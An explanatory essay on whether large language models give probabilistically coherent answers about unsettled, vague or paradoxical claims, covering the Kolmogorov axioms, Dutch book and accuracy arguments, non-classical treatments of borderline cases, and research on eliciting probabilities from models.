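# Whether large language models hold coherent probabilistic beliefs about claims with no determinate truth value

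## What would it mean for a language model to hold coherent probabilistic beliefs?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat systems built on such models answer questions, including questions about how probable something is. Suppose a user asks one of these systems for the probability that life once existed on Mars, and the answer is 0.7. In a separate conversation, a user asks the same system for the probability that life never existed on Mars, and the answer is 0.6. Nobody knows whether Mars ever had life, so nobody can mark either answer right or wrong on its own. But exactly one of the two claims is true, and the two probabilities add up to 1.3. (The conversations have to be separate, because a model with its first answer in view could simply subtract it from 1.)

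The Mars claim is unsettled, meaning that it has a truth value but the available evidence does not determine it. Some other claims may be truth-valueless, meaning that they are neither true nor false. On certain theories, the claim that a man with slightly thinning hair is bald is one of these. "Indeterminate claim" covers both kinds and means any claim that nobody can currently mark true or false. A model's answers about such claims can still be consistent or inconsistent with one another, and probability theory defines what counts as consistent.

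The figures 0.7 and 0.6 are invented, and the best current models are seldom so plainly incoherent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) put related questions to seven models in separate calls and found that they almost always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of a set of alternatives sum to 1. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used harder tests and found substantial incoherence in models' forecasts about stock returns, which increased when the events had richer logical relationships.

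### Credences, the axioms and three rules

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. It differs from a belief about probabilities. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Are Language Models Rational?* Someone who believes with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France believes it very strongly, whereas someone who believes there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France has an odd opinion about chance. Philosophers dispute whether language models have credences at all. Either way, the numbers a model produces can be consistent with one another or not.

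The usual rules for fitting them together come from the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who published them in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a version for sentences, with three axioms:

- No probability is below 0.
- A logical truth, such as "either it rains or it doesn't", has probability 1.
- If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

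Three working rules follow.

Complementarity is the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. A claim and its negation cannot both be true, so by the third axiom the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. One or the other must be true as a matter of logic, so by the second axiom that sum is 1. For example, if rain tomorrow has probability 0.2, no rain has probability 0.8.

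Monotonicity is the rule that a claim cannot be more probable than a claim it implies. If A implies B, the probability of B is the probability of A plus the probability that B is true and A is false, which is at least 0. For example, "George Eliot wrote more than six novels" cannot be more probable than "George Eliot wrote more than five".

Additivity extends the third axiom from two mutually exclusive claims to any finite number of them, by adding one claim at a time. For example, the probability of rolling an even number with a fair die is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6. If exactly one of the claims must be true, they form a partition, and their probabilities sum to 1.

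The axioms rule out certain combinations of credences, but they don't determine how probable life on Mars is. Credences of 0.7 that there is life on Mars and 0.3 that there isn't obey the axioms, and so do credences of 0.01 and 0.99. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, define a set of probabilities as coherent when some probability distribution assigns exactly those numbers to those events. No distribution assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, so that pair is incoherent.

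### The betting argument

The older of the two standard arguments that credences should be coherent goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the statistician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. It treats a credence as the price at which someone would buy or sell a bet. Someone with credence 0.7 in a claim regards 0.70 as a fair price for a bet that pays 1.00 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and will take either side at that price.

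Suppose a bookmaker sells the holder of the Mars credences one bet on each claim. The holder pays 0.70 for the bet on life and 0.60 for the bet on no life, or 1.30 in total. Each bet pays 1.00 if its claim is true and nothing otherwise. Exactly one of the claims is true, so the holder gets back 1.00 and loses 0.30 whether or not Mars had life. A set of bets like this, priced at someone's own probabilities and certain to lose that person money, is called a Dutch book. If the credences summed to 0.80 instead, the bookmaker could buy both bets from the holder for 0.80 and collect 1.00.

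The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that any set of prices that breaks the axioms allows a Dutch book. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the converse, that prices obeying the axioms allow no Dutch book, given suitable limits on the bets. The size of the guaranteed loss can also measure incoherence across many claims.

The argument is weak as financial advice. The holder can refuse to bet, and anyone who could *sell* both bets at the same prices would make a sure gain, taking in 1.30 and paying out only 1.00. The philosopher Alan Hájek addresses the second problem by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people would then also take a sure gain if someone offered it, so the only difference incoherence would make is exposure to a sure loss.

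Ramsey's own remarks suggest a better reading, in which the lost money only illustrates an inconsistency. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on the form in which the options were offered. Someone with the Mars credences, for example, would pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1.00 if Mars never had life. They could get the same payoff for 0.30 by setting aside 1.00 and selling a bet on life for 0.70, because they would keep the 1.00 if there was no life and give it to the buyer if there was. They therefore value the same payoff differently depending on how it is described.

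Even this version of the argument assumes part of its conclusion, as Brian Hedden pointed out in 2013. The price of 0.70 for the bet on life is fair if the possible gain of 0.30 is weighted by 0.7 and the possible loss of 0.70 by 1 minus 0.7. Using 1 minus 0.7 for the loss already assumes complementarity. A holder who instead weighted the loss by the actual credence in no life, 0.6, would get 0.21 − 0.42 = −0.21 and turn the bet down. The break-even prices would then be about 0.54 and 0.46, which sum to 1, so the Dutch book disappears. The argument therefore has most force against a system that treats each of its probabilities, on its own, as a guide to what a bet or an action is worth.

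### The accuracy argument

The second argument leaves money out and asks how far credences lie from the truth. James Joyce, a philosopher, published it in 1998, and Hofweber and colleagues apply it to language models. It needs a measure of distance, and the usual one is the Brier score. Count a true claim as 1 and a false claim as 0, take the difference between that number and the credence, square it, and add up the squares over all the claims. Lower is better. (Some authors divide by the number of claims, which changes no comparison here.)

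| Credence in life, credence in no life | Brier score if Mars had life | Brier score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 is closer to the truth than 0.7 and 0.6 in both columns, so we can tell that it is more accurate without learning anything about Mars. The first pair is said to "dominate" the second.

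We can see why by plotting each pair as a point, with the credence in life on the horizontal axis and the credence in no life on the vertical. The truth must lie at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs are exactly the points on the straight line between them. The point (0.7, 0.6) lies off that line. The nearest point on the line is (0.55, 0.45), which is 0.15 lower on each axis. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each corner by 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, which is the gap in each column of the table.

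Predd and colleagues proved the general version, for any finite number of claims. For every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible case, while no other set does at least as well as a coherent one in every case. In their example, E implies F, but an incoherent forecast violates monotonicity by giving E a probability of 0.95 and F only 0.55. A coherent forecast of 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F has a lower penalty in every case: 0.17 against 0.205 if both events happen, 0.37 against 1.105 if only F does, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither does.

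The theorem holds for scoring rules that are continuous and proper. A rule is proper if forecasters get their lowest expected penalty by announcing their real credence. For someone whose credence in a single claim is 0.6, the expected penalty under squared error is 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. Under absolute error the figures are 0.48 and 0.47, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. The argument about Mars also fails under absolute error, because a pair's two possible penalties always sum to 2. No pair can therefore beat another in both cases, and the pair 0.7 and 0.6 ties with 0.55 and 0.45 in both. Predd and colleagues also assumed that the total penalty is a sum of separate penalties for each claim, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) derives the result from much weaker conditions.

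Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised an objection in 2012 that uses the same two numbers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) recounts it. Someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair that dominates these credences gives heads some number other than 0.7, which contradicts the only evidence available, so perhaps the person may keep the original credences. The objection does show that being dominated by 0.55 and 0.45 is no reason to adopt 0.55 and 0.45. It does less to defend the 0.6, because a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads has a 0.3 chance of tails. At those chances, the pair 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.42, against 0.51 for 0.7 and 0.6. The evidence therefore supports a coherent pair, although that pair scores worse than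 the original if the coin lands tails.

The accuracy argument applies only to something that is supposed to be accurate. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained purely to predict text is not. If its training text is contradictory enough, it may favour both a claim and its negation and still be doing what it was trained to do. They think the argument does apply to models further trained for truthfulness. Both arguments also require that exactly one of a claim and its negation be true, which on some theories is not so for claims about borderline cases.

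### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherence is easy to confuse with calibration and accuracy. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so if a forecaster is calibrated, 70% of the claims they give a probability of 70% turn out true. Accuracy is how close the probability of each claim is to the truth, as measured by the Brier score.

Coherent credences can be inaccurate. Someone with credence 0.95 that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 0.05 that it isn't is coherent, but the capital is Canberra, so the pair gets a Brier score of 1.805, where 2 is the worst possible. Calibration also differs from accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. A second forecaster who gives 0.9 before every wet day and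 0.1 before every dry one is miscalibrated, since it rains every time the forecast is 0.9, but is far more accurate. Counting rain and no rain together, the second forecaster's Brier score is 0.02 a day, compared with an average of 0.42 for the first.

A model can be well calibrated and still be incoherent. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to ten claims, seven of which are true, and 0.6 to ten others, six of which are true. It is perfectly calibrated on these twenty claims, but one claim in the first group could be the negation of one in the second, and their probabilities would then sum to 1.3 instead of 1.

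Only coherence can be checked without knowing the truth. Calibration needs a count of the claims that came true, and accuracy needs the truth value of each one. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using coherence checks to evaluate and train models, and stresses that they require only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the claims. This makes coherence especially important for indeterminate claims, for which calibration and accuracy can't be measured. Andrews adds that a model could pass every check and still have terrible beliefs. The checks can therefore show that something is wrong with a set of answers, but not that any of them is reasonable.

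### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Hofweber and colleagues note that these probabilities attach to tokens rather than claims and reflect how likely each token is to appear in a text. The model's credences therefore cannot be read directly from them. If "heads" follows "the coin landed" 60 times in 100 in the training text, a model that has learned the text perfectly gives "heads" a probability of 0.6 after those words, even if every coin is fair.

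Further training changes a model's output probabilities without turning them into probabilities of events. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that estimating a distribution over texts and predicting the right response call for different output probabilities. For example, if a model is asked whether a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads will land heads, yes or no, the best single answer is always "yes". A model trained to give the best answer should therefore put nearly all its probability on "yes", even though the chance of heads is only 0.7.

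A model can also state a probability in writing, as in the Mars example. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats this written number as a separate channel from the token probabilities behind it. The written answer "0.7" has its own token probability, perhaps 0.4, which is the probability that the model writes "0.7" and is not directly about Mars. A readout is any method of obtaining a probability from a model, whether by asking for a number or by reading token probabilities. Two readouts of one model can disagree about the same claim, so we can only judge a model coherent or incoherent under a particular readout.

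## Do the rules of probability apply to claims with no determinate truth value?

In their current form, the betting and accuracy arguments don't cover claims that are neither true nor false, and philosophers have worked out other rules for credences in such claims. A fair test of a language model's coherence applies each rule only to the claims it governs, so the test has to distinguish indeterminate claims that are merely unsettled from those that have no truth value.

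### Four kinds of indeterminate claim

Most indeterminate claims are of one of these kinds:

- Facts nobody has established, such as whether the number of stars in the universe is even.
- Future events, such as rain in New York tomorrow.
- Borderline cases of vague words, such as whether Joe is rich, when Joe is moderately well off and we know every detail of his finances.
- Paradoxes, such as "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false.

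Facts nobody has established are unsettled. So are future events, on the ordinary view that one of two opposing forecasts will prove right. An old rival view holds that claims about the future are not yet true or false. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* sets out a standard reading of Aristotle on which "either it will rain tomorrow or it won't" is true today, although neither half of it is.

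Borderline cases and paradoxes are the main candidates for claims with no determinate truth value. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, gives an example from the history of physics. Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight. Suppose an object on the Moon has more mass than an object on Earth but weighs less. The way people used "heavier" before Newton doesn't settle whether the object on the Moon is heavier, and Field concludes that there is no fact of the matter.

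The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that there is a fact of the matter in every borderline case, but we can't find it out. Suppose Joe is a borderline case of being rich. Williamson argues that Joe is either rich or not rich, and that if he is rich, it is a fact that he is rich, and if he isn't, it is a fact that he isn't. If Williamson is right, our uncertainty about borderline claims is ordinary uncertainty about unknown facts, and ordinary probability theory covers it. Field finds this "beyond belief". Whether Joe is rich doesn't look like a hidden fact, unlike the answers to some questions about the inside of a black hole, which physics prevents anyone from learning. Field accepts that Joe is either rich or not rich, but rejects the step from "Joe is rich" to "it is a determinate fact that Joe is rich".

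### Rayo's objective probability

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested models on the Rational Probabilistic Belief dataset, which contains what they call claims with indeterminate truth values. They wanted each claim's "objective" probability, which they defined, following the philosopher Agustín Rayo, as the credence that a perfectly rational agent would have in the claim, given perfect information about the world up to now and none about the future.

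This definition suits claims about tomorrow's rain, because an agent who knew the exact state of the atmosphere might still be unsure if the laws of nature leave the outcome open. But it gives a probability of 0 or 1 to almost any claim about the past or present. Freedman and Toni's own example is the diet of the first people in America, which is uncertain because measurements of carbon isotopes in bone are imprecise and the evidence about the climate is doubtful. An agent with perfect information about the past would know what they ate. For such a claim, Freedman and Toni need the credence that the available evidence supports.

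The diet claim is also typical in having a truth value. Another of Freedman and Toni's examples is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. "Slightly" is vague, but the main doubt is about the averages. They had a model generate claims with probabilities between 10% and 90%, including historical and scientific ones, and removed by hand any that could not reasonably have a probability. This procedure favours unsettled claims and would have excluded paradoxes. Complementarity and monotonicity therefore apply to nearly all of their claims, whichever theory of vagueness is correct.

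### Credences that sum to less than 1

Field proposes that our credence in a claim that may lack a truth value should equal the probability that the claim is *determinately* true. Suppose we know only part of Sam's finances, and are 40% sure that Sam is determinately rich, 40% sure that Sam is determinately not rich, and 20% sure that Sam is a borderline case. Our credence that Sam is rich should then be 0.4, and so should our credence that Sam is not rich. These sum to 0.8 because the remaining 0.2 is the probability that Sam is borderline. If we were certain that Sam was not borderline, the credences would sum to 1 and obey the ordinary rules. We are nearly certain that Joe is borderline, so both credences about him should be close to 0.

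Field keeps classical logic. "Sam is rich or Sam is not rich" is a logical truth, so it is determinately true and has credence 1, even though each half has a credence of only 0.4. Additivity therefore fails along with complementarity. In an extreme case, both halves have credence 0. The number −1 has two square roots, which are mathematically indistinguishable. Suppose an isolated community of mathematicians calls them *a* and *b*. One of the two must be the number we call *i*, but no fact makes it *a* rather than *b*. On Field's theory, we should have credence 1 that *i* is *a* or *b*, but credence 0 that it is *a* and the same credence that it is *b*.

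The standard axioms of set theory leave open how many real numbers there are. A mathematician whose credences in a proposed answer and its negation sum to 1 may look for evidence about which is right. One whose credences sum to much less than 1 will regard that search as misguided and think each possibility worth developing, so these low credences don't express disbelief in the usual sense.

Field's credences have the mathematical form of belief functions, which Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s for reasons unconnected with vagueness. A belief function is built from a mass function, which Denœux's *Theory of belief functions* defines as a way of distributing a total of 1 over *sets* of possibilities. In Sam's case, 0.4 goes to the set containing only "rich", 0.4 to the set containing only "not rich", and 0.2 to the set containing both, without being divided between them. The belief in a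 claim is the total mass on sets in which every possibility makes the claim true. "Rich" therefore gets 0.4, "not rich" gets 0.4, and "rich or not rich" gets all three masses, which sum to 1. If all the mass is on single possibilities, the result is an ordinary probability distribution.

Belief functions satisfy an inequality instead of additivity. The belief in "A or B" is *at least* the belief in A plus the belief in B, minus the belief in "A and B".

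A sum below 1 doesn't prove that someone regards a claim as truth-valueless. A cautious forecaster might say only that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6. The lowest probabilities for rain and no rain are then 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 0.7, although nobody doubts that it will either rain or not. Field replies that lowest probabilities can violate the inequality that belief functions must satisfy. For example, someone might have no opinion about a claim C that is unrelated to a fair coin toss. Their lowest probability is 0.5 for "heads", 0.5 for "heads if and only if C", and 0 for both. A belief function would have to give 1 to "one or the other", but its lowest probability is 0.5. Distinguishing a cautious person from one who thinks a claim has no truth value therefore requires their credences in several related claims, not just in the claim and its negation.

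### Counting "neither" as a degree of truth

Field's is not the only way to treat the 20% chance that Sam is borderline. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, compares the options by asking how confident an all-knowing agent should be in a claim that is neither determinately true nor determinately false. The answer serves as the claim's truth value, alongside 1 for true and 0 for false. Everyone else's credence should be a weighted average of truth values, in which each possible case counts in proportion to its probability:

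P(A) = sum over cases of (probability of the case × truth value of A in that case)

If "neither" counts as 0, "Sam is rich" and its negation each get 0.4, as on Field's theory. If it counts as ½, each gets 0.4 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.5. A few philosophers think that paradoxical sentences are both true and false, and they count "both" as 1. A paradoxical sentence with the same 40/40/20 split would then get 0.6, and so would its negation.

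The value of ½ fits theories on which truth comes in degrees. Nicholas J. J. Smith defends one in which credence is expected degree of truth, and he redefines logical consequence so that classically valid arguments remain valid. Dorothy Edgington argued in 1997 that closeness to clear truth has the same structure as probability. Degree theories can agree that "Sam is rich" is half true if Sam is borderline and still disagree about "Sam is rich or Sam is not rich". On the truth tables that Williams uses for half-truth, an "or" claim is only as true as its truer part, so this one is half true if Sam is borderline. If our credence that Sam is borderline is 0.2, our credence in the "or" claim should be 0.8 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. On Edgington's approach, the claim is completely true even if Sam is borderline, so our credence in it should be 1.

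### Why credences of 0.4 and 0.4 allow no Dutch book

Suppose our credences in "Sam is rich" and "Sam is not rich" sum to 0.8. A bookmaker could ordinarily make a sure profit by buying bets on both claims from us for a total of 0.80, because one of the bets would have to pay 1.00. That profit is not guaranteed if a bet pays 1.00 when its claim is determinately true and nothing otherwise. If Sam is determinately rich or determinately not rich, we pay out 1.00 and lose 0.20. But if Sam is borderline, neither bet pays, and we keep the 0.80.

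No other combination of bets guarantees a loss either. Let *x* be the number of bets we buy on "rich" and *y* the number we buy on "not rich", with negative numbers for bets we sell. At a price of 0.40 each, our gains are:

| Case | Probability | Our gain |
|---|---|---|
| Determinately rich | 0.4 | 0.6*x* − 0.4*y* |
| Determinately not rich | 0.4 | −0.4*x* + 0.6*y* |
| Borderline | 0.2 | −0.4*x* − 0.4*y* |

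If we multiply each gain by its probability and add the results, the terms in *x* are 0.24 − 0.16 − 0.08, which is 0, and the terms in *y* also cancel. The weighted average of the three gains is therefore 0, so they can't all be negative, and in at least one case we don't lose.

Paris's *A note on the Dutch Book method* (2001) extends this reasoning to a range of non-classical logics. If bets pay out according to truth values, credences avoid a Dutch book exactly when they are weighted averages of those values. Williams's *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* extends the accuracy argument in a similar way, so neither argument requires every claim to be true or false.

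Which credences guarantee a loss depends on what a bet pays when its claim is neither true nor false. Suppose it pays 0.50. Credences of 0.4 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation then guarantee a loss, because we would sell the two bets for a total of 0.80 and owe 1.00 whether the claim is true, false or neither. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are safe. Suppose instead that a bet pays nothing when its claim is neither, and that we hold credences of 0.5 and 0.5 along with a credence of 0.2 that Sam is borderline. We would then pay 1.20 for three bets, exactly one of which pays 1.00, and lose 0.20.

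The bookmaker could instead cancel the bets and refund the stakes if Sam is borderline. The fair prices are then 0.5 and 0.5 again, but only because Sam is equally likely to be rich or not rich in this example. If the chances of rich, not rich and borderline were 50%, 30% and 20%, the fair prices would be 0.6 and 0.4 under the half-payment rule, and 0.625 and 0.375 under the refund rule.

We therefore can't use the betting argument to decide which theory of borderline cases is correct, since we have to choose a theory, or at least a payment rule, before we can apply it. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński, in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, doubt that the usual notions of bets and Dutch books are much use outside classical logic. Even so, the calculation about Sam shows that credences summing to less than 1 need not be irrational.

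### Which tests are fair

With the same 40/40/20 split, the theories give these results:

| Treatment of "neither" | Claim | Negation | Claim or negation | Complementarity | Monotonicity | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief function (Field) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Half true, "or" as true as its truer part | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Half true, classical structure (Edgington) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
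| Both true and false | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Fails | Holds | Fails |

Monotonicity holds on every theory because no claim implies a less true one. If "Sam is very rich" is determinately true, so is "Sam is rich". The theories disagree about some implications. In classical logic a contradiction implies every claim, but if "Sam is rich and Sam is not rich" can be half true, it can't imply a completely false claim. Such cases rarely matter for tests that use ordinary pairs of claims.

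All three rules are fair tests for unsettled claims, including claims about future events, even if Aristotle was right that these are not yet true or false. Someone who followed Field's rule and thought that no claim about tomorrow's weather was determinately true today would have credence 0 in rain and credence 0 in no rain, which is useless as a forecast. A bet on rain pays out tomorrow, when there will be a fact about whether it rained, so the prices of a bet on rain and a bet on no rain should sum to 1.

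For borderline cases, monotonicity is a fair test, but complementarity is fair only if it penalises just those credences in a claim and its negation that sum to more than 1. A model that gives 0.4 to "Sam is rich" and 0.4 to "Sam is not rich" may fit Field's view, but giving 0.7 and 0.6 conflicts with the views of Field, Smith and Edgington. Tests on partitions need similar care, because if a colour swatch is on the border between red and orange, Field would allow credences near 0 in "red" and in "orange" alongside a credence of 1 in "red or orange".

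An evaluator could instead ask for the probabilities that the claim is determinately true, determinately false and neither, and check that they sum to 1. This check is not quite neutral either, because it may be indeterminate whether Sam is a borderline case, and Field shows that the three credences can then also sum to less than 1. For paradoxes, some philosophers also defend a sum above 1, so monotonicity is the only one of the three rules left to test.

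### How models rate such claims

Models can assign sensible probabilities to claims they can't check, at least when someone else states how likely the claim is. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, wrote 60 statements that no outsider could verify, such as that a woman's boss has two pets. They attributed each to a speaker who thought it "likely", "doubtful" or one of 12 other such expressions, and asked 94 people and ten models how probable the speaker thought it was. Seven of the ten models translated the expressions into numbers much as people did. With trivia statements that were plainly true or false, the models' estimates shifted with the truth of the statement much more than people's did, so a model's own opinion can evidently affect its report of someone else's.

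Other researchers let models rate truth and indeterminacy separately. Their framework is neutrosophic logic, in which a statement has independent degrees of truth, indeterminacy and falsity, each from 0 to 1. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, asked four GPT models to rate five statements in this way, five times each. They also asked the same models to divide a total of 1 among "true", "uncertain" and "false". The average ratings were:

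| Statement | True | Indeterminate | False | "Uncertain" when the total must be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This sentence is false | 0.120 | 0.865 | 0.370 | 0.900 |
| The number of stars is even | 0.160 | 0.865 | 0.280 | 0.482 |
| John is 1.75 metres tall, therefore tall | 0.562 | 0.345 | 0.242 | 0.305 |
| It will rain in New York tomorrow | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.305 | 0.470 |
| Lying to save a life is both right and wrong | 0.605 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 0.515 |

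In 66 of 100 trials, the three separate ratings summed to more than 1, a result that Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache emphasise and call "hyper-truth". This isn't incoherence, because the ratings measure different things and the models were told in the prompt that the ratings need not sum to 1. It is also unsurprising, because numbers chosen at random would exceed 1 more often, in 83% of trials. The paper gives the random rate as 50%, but if each set of three ratings is a point in a cube with sides of length 1, the points whose coordinates sum to 1 or less fill only a sixth of the cube.

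The comparison between the paradox and the stars is more informative. In Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's results, the restricted ratings gave an indeterminacy of 0.900 to the paradox and 0.482 to the stars, while the separate ratings gave both 0.865. This is evidence against their argument that making the total equal 1 hides the difference between paradox and ignorance, but it is slight because there was only one statement of each kind.

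Mason (2026), in *From Scalars to Tensors*, ran a parallel experiment on models from five other companies and found sums above 1 in 84% of trials, almost exactly the rate random answers would give. The models' answers to the paradox differed much as the philosophers' do. Llama 4 Maverick always rated it 0 for truth, 1 for indeterminacy and 0 for falsity, as someone who thought it neither true nor false would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and DeepSeek V3 gave 0.5 for all three. Qwen3 switched between Llama's and Claude's answers.

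Mistral Medium 3.1 usually gave 0, 1 and 0 to both the paradox and the statement about stars. To find out whether models distinguish the two, Mason asked them to list what they could not evaluate and why. In every model, the descriptions for the two statements shared less than 10% of their vocabulary. But descriptions of a self-referring sentence and of counting stars would naturally use different words. A better test would compare several paradoxes on different subjects. Mason's check with obvious truths is more convincing. Average indeterminacy was 0.739 for the original statements but 0.031 for ones such as "2+2=4", so the models were not reporting indeterminacy just because they were asked for a value.

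### The argument from softmax

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache attribute the supposed loss of information to softmax, the calculation that turns a model's raw scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities sum to 1. They argue that this makes truth, falsity and uncertainty share a fixed total, so one can rise only if another falls, and that it prevents a model's output from showing a conflict between them.

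But softmax fixes the total probability of the possible next tokens, not of a claim and its negation. Freedman and Toni give an example in which a model is about to state the probability of a claim as a percentage. Its five likeliest next tokens are "95", with probability 0.803, "90" with 0.179, and "98", "85" and "80" with the remaining 0.018. These token probabilities sum to 1, and the average answer is about 94%. When the model receives the negation in a separate prompt, softmax is applied to new scores. The answer could be 6%, or 94% again, because softmax does not constrain the sum of the two answers.

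The neutrosophic experiments refute the argument, because the models produced every rating through softmax, including those that summed to more than 1. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache prove that such sums are impossible when the ratings must total 1, but that requirement came from their prompt. Even a fixed total doesn't rule out Field's credences, since the masses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 behind them sum to 1.

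The argument does apply to one way of obtaining probabilities. An evaluator can read a model's token probabilities for "true" and "false" and rescale them to sum to 1. If the probabilities were 0.4 for "true", 0.4 for "false" and 0.2 for "neither", rescaling would give 0.5 and 0.5 and discard the 0.2. The evaluator can avoid this loss by keeping "neither" as a third answer.

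## How is a probability obtained from a language model, and which methods suit such claims?

Some methods measure how likely a claim is, and others measure how likely the model's own answer is to be right. These quantities can differ widely. If a user asks whether Mars ever had life, a model may reply that nobody knows. That reply is almost certainly right, so the model's confidence in it should be near 1, but this doesn't tell us how likely life on Mars was. If the model answers "yes", the two quantities are equal, because the answer is right exactly when the claim is true.

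Freedman and Toni distinguish the probability of a claim from uncertainty about the model's answer, which they call "subjective". To estimate the probability of a claim, they tried four methods: asking the model for a number, asking for one after step-by-step reasoning, averaging numeric tokens, and building arguments for and against the claim. Much other research is on confidence scores for detecting wrong answers, and some popular methods in that research, such as checking whether repeated answers agree, don't give the probability of a claim.

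### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how probable the claim is. Freedman and Toni asked for the model's confidence that a statement is "correct, accurate, and truthful", from 0% to 100%, and invited moderate figures if the model was unsure. They chose this wording over three others after trying all four on 468 statements held out from the main test. A model can reply differently to the same prompt, so they averaged five replies.

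Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works with any chat system, but models use very few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models factual and mathematical questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers 100, but only 79% of those answers were right. Every model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better when the scale ran from 0 to 20.

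Probabilities for a claim and its negation can still add up to 100% after rounding. If a model rounds to the nearest 5 percentage points, credences of 72% and 28% become 70% and 30%. But three equally likely alternatives would each get 35%, for a total of 105%.

Freedman and Toni added "Let's think step by step" to the same prompt to get reasoning before the number, and again averaged five replies. By their description, the prompt still told the model to reply with only the score, which may have suppressed some of the reasoning. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee coherence, because a model given a claim and its negation in separate prompts reasons about each separately and may use different evidence.

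*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) tests a variant in which the model writes five estimates in one reply and gives each a weight. Estimates written together depend on one another, so their average is not equivalent to an average of five separate replies.

To check whether a model's stated probability is accurate, an evaluator needs claims whose actual probabilities are known. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, created such claims by simulation. In one example, a memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow and limited access to refinancing, and the claim is that the company will default within a year. The memo omits some of the facts that determine the outcome in the simulation, and the exact probability of default given the facts it includes is 12.3%. They showed 16 models 25 sample memos with their outcomes, then compared the models' probabilities for new memos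 with the exact ones. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on memos about peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 on those about credit risk and covert messages between AI systems. Nobody knows the exact probabilities of unsettled claims outside a simulation.

### Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no"

An evaluator can also ask a model whether a claim is true and read the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. Li, He and Li (2026) did this with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B in *Beyond Calibration*. They added up the probabilities of every version of "yes" among the 100 most likely tokens, ignoring spaces and capitalization, and did the same for "no". They then divided the "yes" total by the sum of both totals.

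Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.20, and other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The readout is the combined probability of "Yes" and "yes" divided by the total for all three tokens, or 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The discarded 0.20 might include the first word of "It is unclear", so an evaluator should also record the total probability of the yes and no tokens, as Li and colleagues did. For an indeterminate claim, a low total may be more informative than the readout.

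As Wagner and Abend's argument implies, the readout may also reflect which answer the model would pick instead of how likely the claim is. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, told GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin and report only the result. Both reported heads in all ten trials, with an average token probability above 0.99 even when the prompt called the coin fair. A token probability near 1 can therefore accompany an event with a probability of one half. The trials don't show that either model would have called the coin biased, because the prompt asked only for the result of a flip.

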